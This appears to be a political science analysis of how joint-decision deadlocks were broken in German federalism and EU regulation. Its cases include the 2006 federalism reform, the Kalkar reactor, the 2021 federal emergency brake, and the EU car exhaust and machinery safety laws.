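In 2003 the parties in the Bundestag proposed that the Länder give up some of their vetoes over federal laws in exchange for the power to legislate alone on more subjects. A commission of the sixteen premiers and sixteen members of the Bundestag worked on the details for over a year. In December 2004 its chairs announced that it had failed, although it had agreed on about 80 per cent of the issues.

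Scharpf (2005), who had taken part in the commission as an expert, attributed the failure mainly to a conflict among the Länder in *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?*. The large and prosperous Länder wanted freedom to make their own policy. The eastern and the small western ones depended on transfers and feared that they would lose a competition for companies and taxpayers. They had agreed to the commission only after new Land boundaries, payments from rich to poor Länder, and separate Land taxes were taken off the agenda.

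The way the commission worked made a bargain harder to reach. It divided the agenda among small groups, each with a narrow subject. Often one side wanted something but had nothing to offer in return within the same subject. The Länder sent generalists who wanted to discuss the division of powers, while specialists from federal ministries defended the existing laws. One Land official complained of sitting through hours of lectures about child care.

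In July 2004 the Constitutional Court changed what would happen if the federal government and the Länder failed to agree. It struck down a federal law on junior professors, and its reasoning allowed the federal government to legislate on many subjects only where differing Land laws would be close to catastrophic. Opponents could now challenge much existing federal law. The federal government needed the Länder's help to fix the problem, and in November it offered them power to legislate on 26 subjects, far more than had seemed possible in the summer.

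The weaker Länder did not want all of the proposed powers, and the list shrank again. Apart from the pay and conditions of their own civil servants, the stronger Länder were left with matters such as shop opening hours and noise from leisure activities. All the Länder officially demanded full control of education, but the federal government refused. The stronger Länder then used their blocking minority to reject the whole package.

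Scharpf found this decision hard to explain as a calculation, because the agreed points would apparently have left everyone better off and the rules on education would have stayed the same either way. His interviews suggested that disappointment at how little the stronger Länder would have gained was a reason. He concluded that party politics had played almost no role, and he doubted that a change of government would make reform much easier.

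Later events cast some doubt on that conclusion. After the 2005 election the CDU/CSU and the SPD again formed a joint government, and within a year they passed a reform along the same lines. Strong and weak Länder were still in conflict, but the parties on both sides of the Bundesrat now governed together, whereas in 2004 premiers from the federal opposition had been prominent among those who refused. The coalition was not the only difference, because the Länder now got most of what they had wanted on education.

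### The 2006 reform and its measured effects

The reform took effect on 1 September 2006. According to Zohlnhöfer's *Der Politikverflechtungsfalle entwischt?* (2009), the Länder gained sole power to legislate on sixteen subjects, many of them narrow. The joint task of building universities ended, but the joint tasks of regional aid and agriculture remained. A Land may now also replace federal law with its own on six other subjects.

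The new Article 84 uses a similar device. A federal law may prescribe how the Länder carry it out without the Bundesrat's consent, provided that each Land may adopt a different procedure. Imposing a uniform procedure still requires that consent. The reform thus removed a veto by loosening pre-emption, because a government that can depart from a rule has less need to block it. But the Länder gained a new veto over laws that oblige them to provide money, goods or services at their own expense. Scharpf (2006), in *Nicht genutzte Chancen der Föderalismusreform*, considered the proposals some improvement but "far from adequate".

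Before the reform passed, Georgii and Borhanian of the Bundestag's research service applied the new rules to the laws of 1998 to 2005. Their study, *Zustimmungsgesetze nach der Föderalismusreform* (2006), found that the share needing consent would have roughly halved, to about a quarter. Burkhart and Manow thought this estimate too optimistic because it assumed that the federal government would always let the Länder choose their own procedures. They also found a smaller reduction for disputed laws than for uncontroversial ones, and did not expect legislation to become much faster.

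The share did fall, but by much less than half, as the Bundestag's figures show.

| Parliamentary term | Laws needing consent | Times the Bundesrat refused consent | Laws that failed after a refusal or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 59.2% | 33 | 11 |
| 1998–2002 | 54.8% | 19 | 10 |
| 2002–2005 | 50.6% | 21 | 5 |
| 2005–2009 | 41.8% | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–2013 | 38.3% | 14 | 4 |
| 2013–2017 | 35.8% | 2 | 2 |
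| 2017–2021 | 37.8% | 4 | 1 |
| 2021–2025 | 34.7% | 7 | 2 |

The reform cannot account for all of the decline, because some of it came earlier. The drop in refusals is even weaker evidence of the reform's effect, because since late 2013 parties in opposition at federal level have rarely governed a Land without a partner from the federal coalition, and the Bundesrat has seldom had a solid opposition bloc. Stecker (2016), in *The effects of federalism reform on the legislative process in Germany*, examined all federal legislation from 1978 to 2016 and estimated that the reform had reduced the threat of a veto by around 17 per cent. In tax law the threat remained at about 65 per cent. The 2003 commission had left the financial ties between the two levels largely alone, and the reform kept the Bundesrat's veto over tax laws.

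Zohlnhöfer examined the laws that had escaped the Bundesrat's veto in the reform's first year, of which there were at most 22 by the government's own count. The Bundesrat had not sent any of them to the committee that settles disputes between the two chambers, and the established parties had agreed on 13. He also applied the new rules to 69 major decisions of the SPD–Green government of 1998 to 2005. Eleven would no longer have needed the Bundesrat's consent, including several disputed health reforms, while two or three would have needed it for the first time. He judged that at least six laws would have come out closer to what the government wanted. The reform therefore gave future governments somewhat more room on important laws, though it first affected mostly routine ones.

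The Länder made limited use of their new freedom in the first two years and often coordinated with one another instead. Nine of them wrote a common draft for their laws on youth prisons, and a Länder working group drew up common standards for smoking bans in restaurants. No federal law required this, but politicians in neighbouring Länder did not want very different rules across their borders.

Joint financing soon returned as well. The reform had barred the federal government from giving grants on subjects where it could not legislate, including schools. Within about a year, the federal government set up a fund to expand child care, arguing that the expansion would help the economy and fell under its power over public welfare. Zohlnhöfer cited the fund as proof that the ban was easy to get round.

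Later amendments to the Basic Law openly restored joint action. A second federalism reform, in 2009, dealt mainly with public debt but also allowed the two levels to plan and run IT systems together. Since 2010 the Basic Law has provided for jointly run job centres, and since 2015 it has again allowed broad federal support for universities, generally with the consent of every Land. A 2019 amendment allowed federal grants for schools throughout the country. Although separating powers had removed the need for consent, the Länder still could not easily pay for some tasks alone.

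### Consent and party competition

The Bundesrat's veto matters most when the federal opposition parties hold a majority there. Burkhart (2009) describes how these parties carry their conflict with the government into the Bundesrat. The decision rule lets them block legislation, but they may do so to win the next election rather than to protect the interests of any Land. Scharpf's original theory concerned governments that defend their own powers and budgets, so a blockade of this kind only partly supports it.

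Open blockades were rare. From 1996 the last government of Helmut Kohl, the CDU chancellor, faced an opposition majority in the Bundesrat, and nearly 60 per cent of its bills needed consent. Bräuninger and König (2000) point out that over 90 per cent of them passed, a record. That figure may understate the veto's effect, because a government can weaken a bill before introducing it to avoid a veto. Burkhart and Manow (2006), in *Gesetzgebung im deutschen Bikameralismus*, tested this with data on legislation from 1976 to 2002 and found that governments did restrain themselves in advance.

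The SPD–Green government found several ways round the Bundesrat. It split bills so that the most important parts didn't need the Bundesrat's consent, and it used money for unrelated purposes to win over Länder governed by mixed coalitions. Sometimes the Bundesrat wanted more change than the government did. When the government planned to lower the top rate of income tax to 45 per cent, the Bundesrat pushed it down to 42.

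Zohlnhöfer's strongest evidence against blaming the veto is that the government's reforms were just as incoherent where the Bundesrat's consent was not needed, as in much of labour-market law, pension policy and the environmental tax reform. The government postponed or softened unpopular measures because some Land election was always close. In 1999 the SPD lost several of these elections after announcing spending cuts. It then avoided further cuts and postponed its planned health reform until after the next federal election.

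## Two German safety disputes decided by the federal government

Constitutional reform takes years and needs the Länder's votes. In two disputes over public safety, the federal government instead tried to override the Länder with powers it already had. In 1988 it instructed North Rhine-Westphalia on how to handle the licence for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, but the reactor never went into operation. In April 2021 it replaced an agreement on pandemic restrictions with a federal law, and the restrictions took effect within days of the law's passage.

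### How the Länder license nuclear plants

The Kalkar plant was a fast breeder, a type of reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. West Germany built it with Belgium and the Netherlands. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" (*Kalkar Case 1*, trans. Kommers 1997). The government of North Rhine-Westphalia had to judge whether the plant met this standard.

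When the Länder carry out federal laws, the federal government may usually check only that they act lawfully. But the Länder execute nuclear law "on federal commission", so the federal ministry may also tell them what to decide, as Gille (2002) explains in *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*. The ministry must send its instructions to the Land's government, not to the officials below it, and may not take over the procedure and issue the licence itself.

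North Rhine-Westphalia licensed the reactor in stages, beginning in December 1972. With each partial licence, it had to declare that the plant as a whole still seemed fit for approval, so every stage gave the Land a chance to reconsider the earlier ones.

### Why North Rhine-Westphalia withheld approval

The SPD, which governed North Rhine-Westphalia, had long supported the reactor but turned against nuclear energy after losing power at federal level in 1982. Marth (1992) recounts the change in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. He worked on the breeder programme and regretted its end, so his account of the opponents calls for some caution. In May 1985 the SPD won an absolute majority in the Land, and the builders finished the plant the same month. Friedhelm Farthmann, who had granted about a dozen of the partial licences as a Land minister, now opposed starting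 it up.

The Land granted its last partial licence in October 1985. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, Reimut Jochimsen, the Land minister in charge, said at a press conference that he could no longer give a favourable judgement on the whole plant. He cited similarities with the Chernobyl reactor and faults found during testing, and he doubted the calculations of how much energy a runaway chain reaction would release. That August the SPD resolved to abandon nuclear power within ten years.

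The federal Reactor Safety Commission, an expert body, found major differences between the reactor and Chernobyl. The head of the main inspection organisation wrote that there was no safety reason not to operate it and that the decision was now political. But experts and politicians had disagreed about the reactor before the SPD changed its mind. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) contains separate majority and minority recommendations on whether to start it. The Land's policy clearly favoured closure, but that alone does not prove that its safety concerns were a pretext.

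### The instruction and the 1990 ruling

On 27 April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, instructed North Rhine-Westphalia to adopt his legal view of the judgement on the whole plant. He also told the Land to accept the Reactor Safety Commission's assessment of Chernobyl and order no more expert reports on the subject. He did not instruct it to grant the licence. The Land waited almost half a year, until the day before the deadline, to complain to the Constitutional Court that he had violated its rights as a state.

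On 22 May 1990 the Court rejected the complaint on every point. It held that a Land always keeps the power to act towards outsiders, for example by issuing a licence, but can decide the substance of a case only until the federal government claims that power. Before issuing an instruction, the federal government must let the Land comment. The Land must then obey, even if it considers the instruction unlawful, unless the federal government demands something utterly irresponsible.

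### Why the reactor never ran

The ruling established who could decide but did not speed up the work. According to Marth, Land officials reopened questions that earlier licences had settled, hired new experts who needed time to learn the subject, and treated faults at foreign plants as grounds for further studies. The newspaper *Die Zeit* called this "kalkarisieren" ("to Kalkar").

German law set no deadline for the licence. The operator could have sued the Land for failing to act, but the Dutch economics minister told parliament in *Vragen van de leden Feenstra en K. Zijlstra over de snelle kweekreactor* (Feenstra, Zijlstra and Andriessen, 1991) that the German government thought such a suit hopeless. The Land had been very active, sending the operator a great many questions, and the Constitutional Court had left the Land considerable freedom over what to examine.

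The federal government could have sent further instructions as each new dispute arose. Marth complained that the federal government had no visible strategy and never set up a technical team to follow the Land's work closely. He also conceded that two levels of government cannot rely permanently on instructions to deal with each other.

Keeping the idle plant in working order cost DM 105 million a year. The federal research ministry, the electricity companies and Siemens shared the bill until March 1991, when they refused to keep paying. The Dutch government objected that Germany had promised to bring the plant into service and that only the three partner governments together could end the project. But its partners could not outvote Germany on its own budget, and the project could not continue without German money. It had cost just over DM 7 billion, against an early estimate of about DM 1.5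 billion. The site has been an amusement park since 1996, according to KuLaDig's *Wunderland Kalkar* (2012).

Support for the reactor had weakened outside North Rhine-Westphalia too, although the research ministry blamed that state alone. In 1987 the Liberals, part of the federal coalition, had demanded a review of the reactor's value for research. The review was favourable, but a year later the head of one electricity company still denied that the reactor was valuable for research. No one in Europe had firm plans for the commercial breeders that Kalkar was supposed to lead to. A more determined federal government might have got further with the same legal powers.

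Federal instructions worked better at Biblis, a nuclear plant in Hesse. Between 1994 and 1997 the Hessian government drafted several orders to close one of the plant's reactors temporarily, and the federal ministry stopped each of them by instruction. The reactor was already licensed, so it would keep running if Hesse did nothing. At Kalkar, the plant would stay idle unless state officials finished a long and complicated task that their own government opposed. A right to instruct is therefore much more useful for stopping a lower government from acting than for making it carry out a task.

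### Pandemic rules that the Länder did not apply

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the chancellor and the premiers of the sixteen Länder met regularly to agree on restrictions. Their agreements had no legal force until each Land wrote them into its own regulations. *The research on the dynamics of the Corona pandemic in Germany* notes that the federal Infection Protection Act set a threshold of 50 weekly infections per 100,000 inhabitants for "comprehensive" measures, but the Länder chose the measures.

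On 3 March 2021 the conference agreed to reopen public life in steps, with an "emergency brake" that would bring back the earlier restrictions where weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 for three days in a row. Several Länder did not apply it as agreed. Brandenburg at first set its own limit at 200, and North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops open to customers with a negative test. Later that month the conference agreed on an extended Easter shutdown, which Chancellor Angela Merkel withdrew a day later as unworkable.

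The March brake was fairly strict, so the premiers had not settled on the lowest common denominator. They could agree to it because they kept the power not to apply it. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek et al., 2021) compared the resulting rules. At the same level of infection, some Länder let five or more people meet and others did not. Hamburg had a night curfew three weeks before the federal government imposed one.

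### The federal emergency brake

The federal cabinet approved a bill on 13 April 2021, the Bundestag passed it on 21 April, and it entered into force on 23 April as the "federal emergency brake". The threshold was again a seven-day total of 100 infections per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days in a district or a city with district status. But the restrictions now followed directly from the statute, as the Constitutional Court later explained (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2022), so no Land had to decide anything. Two days after a district met the condition, a night curfew and limits on private meetings took effect and restaurants had to close. Schools had to stop teaching in person at a higher threshold of 165. The Länder could still adopt stricter rules, and the brake expired on 30 June.

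The government presented the bill as not needing the Bundesrat's consent. A law needs consent only where the Basic Law expressly requires it, as the legal scholar Burgi stresses. The bill could avoid those requirements because its restrictions applied directly to people and businesses and did not prescribe a uniform procedure for Land authorities.

This mattered politically because consent requires an absolute majority of the Bundesrat's votes, so an abstention counts as a refusal. Coalition governments in the Länder usually abstain when their parties disagree. A consent requirement would therefore have given a veto to many of the governments whose uneven rules had prompted the bill. Several premiers criticised the bill in the Bundesrat on 22 April, but the chamber let it pass.

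The federal government could not write further rules on its own. It could make exemptions by regulation, for instance for vaccinated people, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2021) noted that such regulations needed the consent of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

The Court ruled on the brake on 19 November 2021, almost five months after the brake had expired. In *Bundesnotbremse I* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021), the judges held that pandemic restrictions must meet all the usual conditions for limiting basic rights. They considered a general curfew permissible only in an extreme emergency, but found that the situation in April had justified this one. By upholding the law, they also accepted that it had not needed the Bundesrat's consent. In a separate decision, they upheld the school closures on the basis of what the legislature could have known in April. According to the Court's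 press release, reproduced by LabourNet (2021), the judges also recognised for the first time that children have a right to schooling that they can assert against the state.

### What the brake achieved

Schuppert and colleagues compared infections among the Länder before and after 24 April, when the restrictions first applied. After that date, infections fell steeply and at similar rates across the country. Hamburg had already adopted similar restrictions and showed no significant change, which is consistent with the idea that the restrictions mattered.

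The timing makes it hard to credit the law with the whole decline. *Starker Effekt von Schnelltests* (Mohring, Burger and colleagues, 2021) dates the clear fall in new cases from 27 April and estimates that an infection took about 7.6 days on average to appear in the official figures. Most of the cases reported that day must therefore have begun around 19 or 20 April, before the Bundestag had voted. People may have become more careful because they expected the law, but the restrictions cannot explain the turning point.

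Mohring and colleagues also modelled how the epidemic would have gone without vaccination, without additional testing or without reduced contacts. All three helped to a similar degree, though testing helped most. Their figure for contacts includes voluntary caution and weather, so it does not measure the effect of the law. The brake made the rules more uniform and may have sped up the decline, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of its separate effect.

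Tying restrictions to reported cases also gave districts an incentive to test less. Suppose 200 people per 100,000 catch the virus in a district each week. If the district detects 40 per cent of them, it reports 80 cases per 100,000 and stays open. If it tests more and detects 60 per cent, it reports 120 and must close, even though infections are no higher and it has found more of the people who need to isolate. Mohring and colleagues warned that school closures could then reduce testing again. The case threshold, like the computing threshold in the AI Act, was a proxy for a danger that nobody could measure directly.

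### Why one override worked faster

| | Kalkar | Federal emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Instruction to a Land | Federal law binding people and businesses |
| Speed | Abandoned almost three years after the instruction | In force ten days after the cabinet approved the bill |
| Expiry date | None | 30 June 2021 |
| Public urgency | Disputed need for the reactor | Rising infections |
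| Work left to the Länder | The whole licensing procedure | Counting cases and enforcing the rules |
| If a Land took no decision | The reactor stayed idle | The restrictions applied |

The urgency of the pandemic helped the bill pass the Bundestag, and its expiry date made the premiers' loss of power easier to accept. But urgency had not been enough to make the Länder apply their own agreement in March. The federal law changed what happened if the Länder did nothing, which Töpfer's instruction at Kalkar could not do.

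The federal government still depended on the Länder, because Land and local authorities counted infections and enforced the curfew. If they had refused, an automatic threshold would have achieved little. The method would not have transferred easily to Kalkar, because judging whether a reactor is safe is harder to automate than triggering a ban.

### The case for leaving the decision with the Länder

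A federal override can also blur who is responsible. In 2000 the federal government, now an SPD–Green coalition, negotiated the end of nuclear power and safety work at Biblis directly with the electricity companies, and left Hesse out. The Constitutional Court allowed this in 2002 because the talks had produced nothing legally binding. Two judges, Udo Di Fabio and Rudolf Mellinghoff, dissented, arguing that a strict division of powers keeps both levels of government independent and lets citizens see who is responsible for a decision.

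Requiring two governments to approve a dangerous plant also has an advantage. If one of them underestimates the risk, the other can stop the project, and people near Kalkar could vote for the Land government that had to license the plant there. The disadvantage is that a safe plant may stand idle because one government opposes the technology. But federal control would not have removed party politics from the decision. At Biblis the federal ministry blocked closure orders under one coalition and withdrew its instructions in 1999 under the next.

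During the pandemic, the Länder were free to set their own rules, so Hamburg could act before the rest of the country was ready. The resulting differences between Länder also made it possible for Schuppert and colleagues to show that infections in early April grew more slowly under strict contact limits than under looser ones. The federal brake preserved some of this freedom by setting only a minimum, so a Land could still do more without waiting for the others.

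## How the EU got past national vetoes on product and workplace safety

The European Community had fewer ways to override its members than the German federal government has to override the Länder. Until the 1980s, almost any member government could veto a common product rule. Between 1979 and 1987, a court judgment, a simpler way of writing technical laws and a treaty change weakened that veto. The Community then adopted limits on car exhaust and rules on workplace safety that were much stricter than many observers had expected. These laws are the strongest historical evidence against the prediction that joint decisions end at the lowest common denominator.

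Scharpf himself had made that prediction for this field. *Social Dumping or Innovative Regulation?* (Eichener, 1993) quotes him writing in 1990 that the Community could not enforce a high level of health protection and safety at work, even with majority voting. He expected either common rules at the lowest level or no common rules, with each country accepting the others' standards. He later rejected this reading of his theory.

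### A court judgment, shorter laws and majority votes

The founding treaty required unanimity for common product rules, and the Luxembourg compromise, an understanding reached in 1966, preserved national vetoes in other fields. Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, describe the years before 1987 as a period of legislative gridlock. This gridlock also gave the Court of Justice more freedom, because governments could not easily agree on laws to override its rulings.

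The European Court of Justice used that freedom in 1979. Quimbee's *Rewe-Zentral Aktiengesellschaft v. Bundesmonopolverwaltung fur Branntwein (Cassis de Dijon Case)* explains that German law required liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, so the importer Rewe-Zentral could not sell Cassis de Dijon, a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. The Court held that such a rule was a forbidden restriction on imports. A country could keep out a product lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only for a good reason, such as protecting public health or consumers.

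The judgment changed the default without a vote by any government. Before it, each country could exclude what it liked if governments failed to agree on a common rule. Afterwards, foreign products could generally come in even without a common rule. Eichener thought this left countries with strict safety rules in a weak position, because they could no longer do much to keep out cheaper, less safe machines. Scharpf thought they could still refuse such machines where their own rules were an appropriate means of protection. The exceptions the Court listed support Scharpf's view, and they also explain why cars and machines still needed common rules.

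In the mid-1980s the Community stopped trying to write every technical detail into its laws. Under this "New Approach", a law on a group of products sets only basic safety requirements, and private standards bodies work out how to meet them. The standards are not legally binding, so a manufacturer may satisfy the law another way. Ministers no longer had to agree on the shape of a guard or the position of a switch. Expert committees settled many of the remaining details, and Scharpf cited research finding that their discussions came close to problem-solving.

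The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting for most single-market laws. The new Article 100a, the forerunner of the AI Act's main legal basis, set the threshold at roughly five-sevenths of the governments' weighted votes. It required the Commission to base its safety proposals on a high level of protection, and it let countries keep stricter national rules under certain conditions. Article 118a, also new, allowed majority votes on minimum standards for workers' health and safety.

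All twelve governments had to ratify the Act, so each agreed to give up a veto, which Scharpf's account had made seem unlikely. They kept unanimity for taxes and most employment rights. The Council also continued to seek consensus, though Tsebelis and Garrett had no doubt that the new voting rule affected how governments reached it.

### Car exhaust limits

The first European limits on car exhaust were the kind of weak compromise that the theory predicts. The historical study *Liberal Environmentalism* says they reflected just the lowest common denominator. West Germany campaigned for stricter limits in the 1980s, and in March 1985 ministers agreed to phase them in between 1989 and 1994, starting with large cars (*E.E.C. opts for ‘clean’ cars*, The Press, 1985). The ministers agreed on only an interim limit for small cars, which made up about half the market.

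In June 1985 a majority of governments supported the details of new exhaust emission limits, according to *The Exhaust Emission Standards of the European Community* (1987). Adoption still required unanimity, and Denmark held out because it thought the limits too lax. The Council adopted them in December 1987, after the Single European Act allowed it to outvote Denmark. The first effect of majority voting was therefore to pass a fairly weak law over the objections of a government that wanted stricter limits.

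The governments then turned to the final limit for small cars. Its main figure was the combined weight of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides a car could emit during a standard test. Peter Bottomley, a British transport minister, set out the options in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1988).

| Grams per test | What small cars would need | Added cost (Commission's estimate) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Existing technology | None | In force in 1988 |
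| 15 | Modest changes | Not given | Interim limit adopted in 1987 |
| 12 | Electronic ignition, usually no catalytic converter | Not given; "little" in Britain's view | Preferred by Britain and several others |
| 8 | A simple catalytic converter | 4.5% | Proposed by the Commission |
| 5 | A three-way converter with electronic engine control | 13–15% | Preferred by Denmark and several others |

Every major car-producing country except Germany thought a limit of 8 grams was too strict. But on 16 June 1988 a blocking minority in the Council insisted on 5 grams (written answer, Hansard 1988), so these countries had no prospect of getting 12. Britain accepted 8 grams and its allies followed. Bottomley explained that British carmakers preferred an early agreement at 8 grams to more delay, because they had to design new models for several possible limits until they knew the law.

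At the end of June a qualified majority backed a limit of 8 grams. Several governments that wanted stricter limits had asked for a firm commitment to 5 grams later in the 1990s and for the freedom to offer tax incentives for cleaner cars. They got only a review of the limits in 1991. The proposed law would also have stopped them from setting stricter limits at home, while letting other countries set weaker ones.

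The agreement did not last. The Single European Act had also given the European Parliament a second reading of single-market laws, under the cooperation procedure. If the Commission accepted the Parliament's amendments, the Council could pass the amended text by qualified majority but needed unanimity to change it. In April 1989 the Parliament demanded limits like those in the United States, and the Commission accepted. The governments could now return to the 8-gram limit only if all of them agreed.

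In May Britain said it would support the Commission's new proposal because it wanted an agreement as soon as possible (Hansard, 1989). In June the Council agreed on a limit of 5 grams, which every new small car would have to meet from the end of 1992. The British government told Parliament that, with the technology of the time, this meant a three-way converter (Hansard, 1989). The political scientist Katharina Holzinger, who had examined the negotiations at length in *Politik des kleinsten gemeinsamen Nenners?* (1994), wrote about the law in a chapter titled *A surprising success in EC environmental policy* (1995).

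The procedure explains why the governments could not weaken the proposal, but not why they accepted it. In the simple model used earlier, a government that wants 12 grams should prefer the interim limit of 15 to a new limit of 5. The large car-producing countries had enough votes to let the proposal fail, so they must have expected failure to lead to something worse than a lenient limit. Carmakers would still not have known what to build, and the strict countries might have used tax incentives to favour cleaner cars, which would have forced manufacturers to make different versions for different markets. Public concern about the environment had also grown, and the Council met a week before European elections.

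It is harder to say whether 5 grams was better policy than 8. The British government had estimated that the stricter limit would cost about three times as much and would reduce nitrogen oxides, but would not significantly affect hydrocarbons or ozone. A critic in the Commons replied that under the 8-gram compromise smaller European cars would pollute about twice as much as American ones. The Community later extended the small-car standards to all passenger cars, as the preamble to *Directive 98/69/EC* recounts.

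### Machinery and workplace safety

Eichener compared the workplace laws that the Community adopted from 1989 onwards with those of its twelve members. He judged the Community's overall level of protection to be at the very top of the range and possibly above that of every member state. Only Denmark and the Netherlands already had a similar approach. Many people in countries with strict workplace rules had feared that the single market would instead force them to relax those rules.

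Safety law in most member states dealt with accidents and recognised diseases. In Germany, employers had to meet precise requirements, but otherwise had to act only when an inspector or works council demanded it. The Community's framework law of 1989 made employers responsible for every aspect of health and safety at work, including the strain of monotonous tasks. A 1990 law on computer screens required regular breaks or changes of activity and gave workers the right to eye tests.

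The Machinery Directive of 1989 required manufacturers to look for dangers throughout a machine's life and deal with them in a fixed order. Eichener illustrates the method with a circular saw. The maker first lists its hazards, such as the blade, noise, dust and vibration, and judges how likely and how serious each one is. The maker must then remove as much danger as possible through the design and protect against what is left, for example with a guard over the blade. The maker may rely on warnings and training only after taking these steps.

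Germany had worried about weak European rules more than most countries, yet it cast the only vote against this law. Under unanimity, that vote would have stopped it. Part of the German resistance was about who held power rather than the level of safety. Eichener thought that German unions disliked European product rules mainly because the rules took power away from the accident insurance bodies that unions and employers ran together. This fits Scharpf's view that institutions defend their own powers.

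Eichener credited much of the outcome to the Commission, which had an interest in expanding its own role and negotiated with experts and interest groups as well as governments. The Commission had another reason to propose strict standards, because countries had the right to keep stricter national rules. If its proposal was weak, some might use that right and the market would stay divided.

Eichener also acknowledged limits to the comparison. Denmark, for example, had tighter rules on substances that cause cancer, and Germany on radiation. Countries also protected people in different ways. For electrical safety, Germany relied mainly on safe appliances and France on safety switches, and neither method is simply stricter. Most of the directives had yet to take effect, so his findings concern what governments agreed to, not how much safer workplaces became. According to Eurogip (2018), a much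 later evaluation found that poor monitoring and application had made the Machinery Directive less effective.

### Rules on products and rules on production

In *What Have We Learned?*, Scharpf (2001) accepted that case studies such as Eichener's had found effective protection in some fields, but replied that these were mostly fields in which governments share an interest in market access. A manufacturer that has to build a different version for each country loses the advantage of a large market. Industry therefore tends to want one common product rule, even if that rule is stricter than it would like, and this helps the countries holding out for a high standard.

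A rule on how goods are produced, such as a limit on working hours or on a factory's waste, does not open markets, so exporters and consumers have little reason to support it. Scharpf expected negotiations on such rules to produce, at best, minimum standards that countries with weak rules could accept, and he thought the evidence largely confirmed this.

Scharpf pointed out that manufacturers build much of workplace safety into machines, software and office equipment, which they want to sell across Europe. The Machinery Directive was therefore in effect a product rule, although workplace safety seems to be a matter of production. The same reasoning fits the car limits, where uncertainty and the threat of a divided market helped persuade Britain to agree.

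This explanation fits the 1989 framework law less well, because an employer's duty to train staff or reduce monotonous work does not help firms sell machines abroad. Perhaps governments found these broad duties easier to accept because their own inspectors would enforce them, but majority voting mattered too. In its 2006 review, ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, contrasted the inertia in social legislation with large changes in market rules, including those on machinery. That contrast is closer to the pattern Scharpf expected.

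His distinction has exceptions in both directions. European countries never agreed on a common electrical plug, because replacing all the sockets would cost too much. After the outbreak of BSE, or mad cow disease, shoppers cared how farmers fed their cattle. This gave producers in countries with lax rules a reason to want strict rules on production, since customers might otherwise boycott their meat.

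By this reasoning, the AI Act's duties for frontier models resemble product rules. They apply to any model on the EU market, so a company cannot avoid them by developing its model in a more lenient country. Limits on how a company trains or tests a model before release would be closer to production rules, and governments hoping to attract AI companies would have more reason to resist them.

### Ways out in other policy areas

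Falkner's 2011 collection describes similar ways around deadlock in fields from farming to foreign policy. The most powerful of these don't need the governments' votes. Leiren reports, for example, that the Commission pushed its energy policy through by using its power to enforce competition law. An EU body can also make refusal less attractive to governments. In the 1970s the Commission warned them that pending court cases on equal pay might prove expensive for employers, and the governments adopted a joint law on equal pay.

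Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, show that the Court's power reached even health care, which national governments had long assumed was their own business. In 1998 the Court ruled, in cases about a pair of spectacles and dental treatment, that patients could get these in another member state without prior permission and still be reimbursed. It later extended the principle to other treatment outside hospitals and, with more restrictions, to hospital care. Critics called for a treaty amendment to reverse the rulings, but governments never adopted one. Martinsen and Falkner call this a "court-decision trap" because governments may be unable to undo a ruling even when all of them dislike it.

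The legal basis chosen for a law can also decide which voting rule applies. Article 118a allowed majority votes on workers' health and safety, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had thought it too technical to matter. Its key terms were unclear, so other governments could treat a limit on working time as a health measure and avoid the unanimity rule for employment law. The vague wording made it easier to pass laws, but to Britain's disadvantage. The chapters on the environment and on justice policy also found that governments sometimes reached a compromise by making a law less clear or coherent.

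Sometimes governments hand the decision to another body. Since the early 1990s, European employers' associations and trade unions have been able to negotiate agreements that the Council then turns into law. In almost twenty years they produced three agreements covering all industries, on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts. Employers were usually willing to compromise only when they expected legislation if the talks failed. In financial regulation, governments negotiated only the main principles and left technical measures to specialised committees.

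An opt-out lets other governments go ahead without the one that objects. Britain stayed out of the social policy agreement attached to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and joined after Labour came to power in 1997. Governments can also settle a dispute in stages, as they did when they agreed limits for large cars first and left small cars until later. They may never reach the second stage, but in this case they did, and it led to much stricter rules.

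Habits of compromise matter most in foreign policy, where each government usually has a veto. Research on the subject found that governments moved away from their original positions because they were in daily contact and expected to need one another again. Large countries also wanted the others to see them as committed members.

Later research added exits from deadlock that depend on politics outside the usual negotiations. EU governments had disagreed over accounting rules for decades before the Commission persuaded them to adopt international standards. Kudrna and Muller (2017) call this a "global exit". The standards brought advantages outside Europe and seemed more legitimate than a rule favoured by one member state. Once member states had committed themselves internationally, the Commission could also resist demands to return control to national governments.

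Public attention can make a veto harder to bargain away, because a government that has promised its voters to resist cannot easily give way for an unrelated concession. Gheyle (2022), in *Evading Vetoes*, calls this a "politicized decision trap". In October 2016, for example, the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada while much of Europe watched. Gheyle reviewed research on contested trade agreements and found that negotiators often avoided deadlock by anticipating vetoes, engaging with those who held them or defusing the conflict.

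### The missing failures

Leiren objected that Falkner's collection covers almost only escapes from deadlock, and the objection also applies to most of this research. Holzinger's chapter on small cars appeared in a book about 24 successes in environmental policy. Gheyle wanted to explain why trade agreements had survived, and Kudrna and Muller studied a stalemate that had ended.

Looking only at the three agreements between employers and unions would overstate how well their negotiations worked as a way around the Council, because other talks failed or never began, including those on sexual harassment and on consulting employees in national companies. Testing whether a way around deadlock works would require comparing disputes in which governments tried it with similar ones in which they did not, and counting the failures in both groups.

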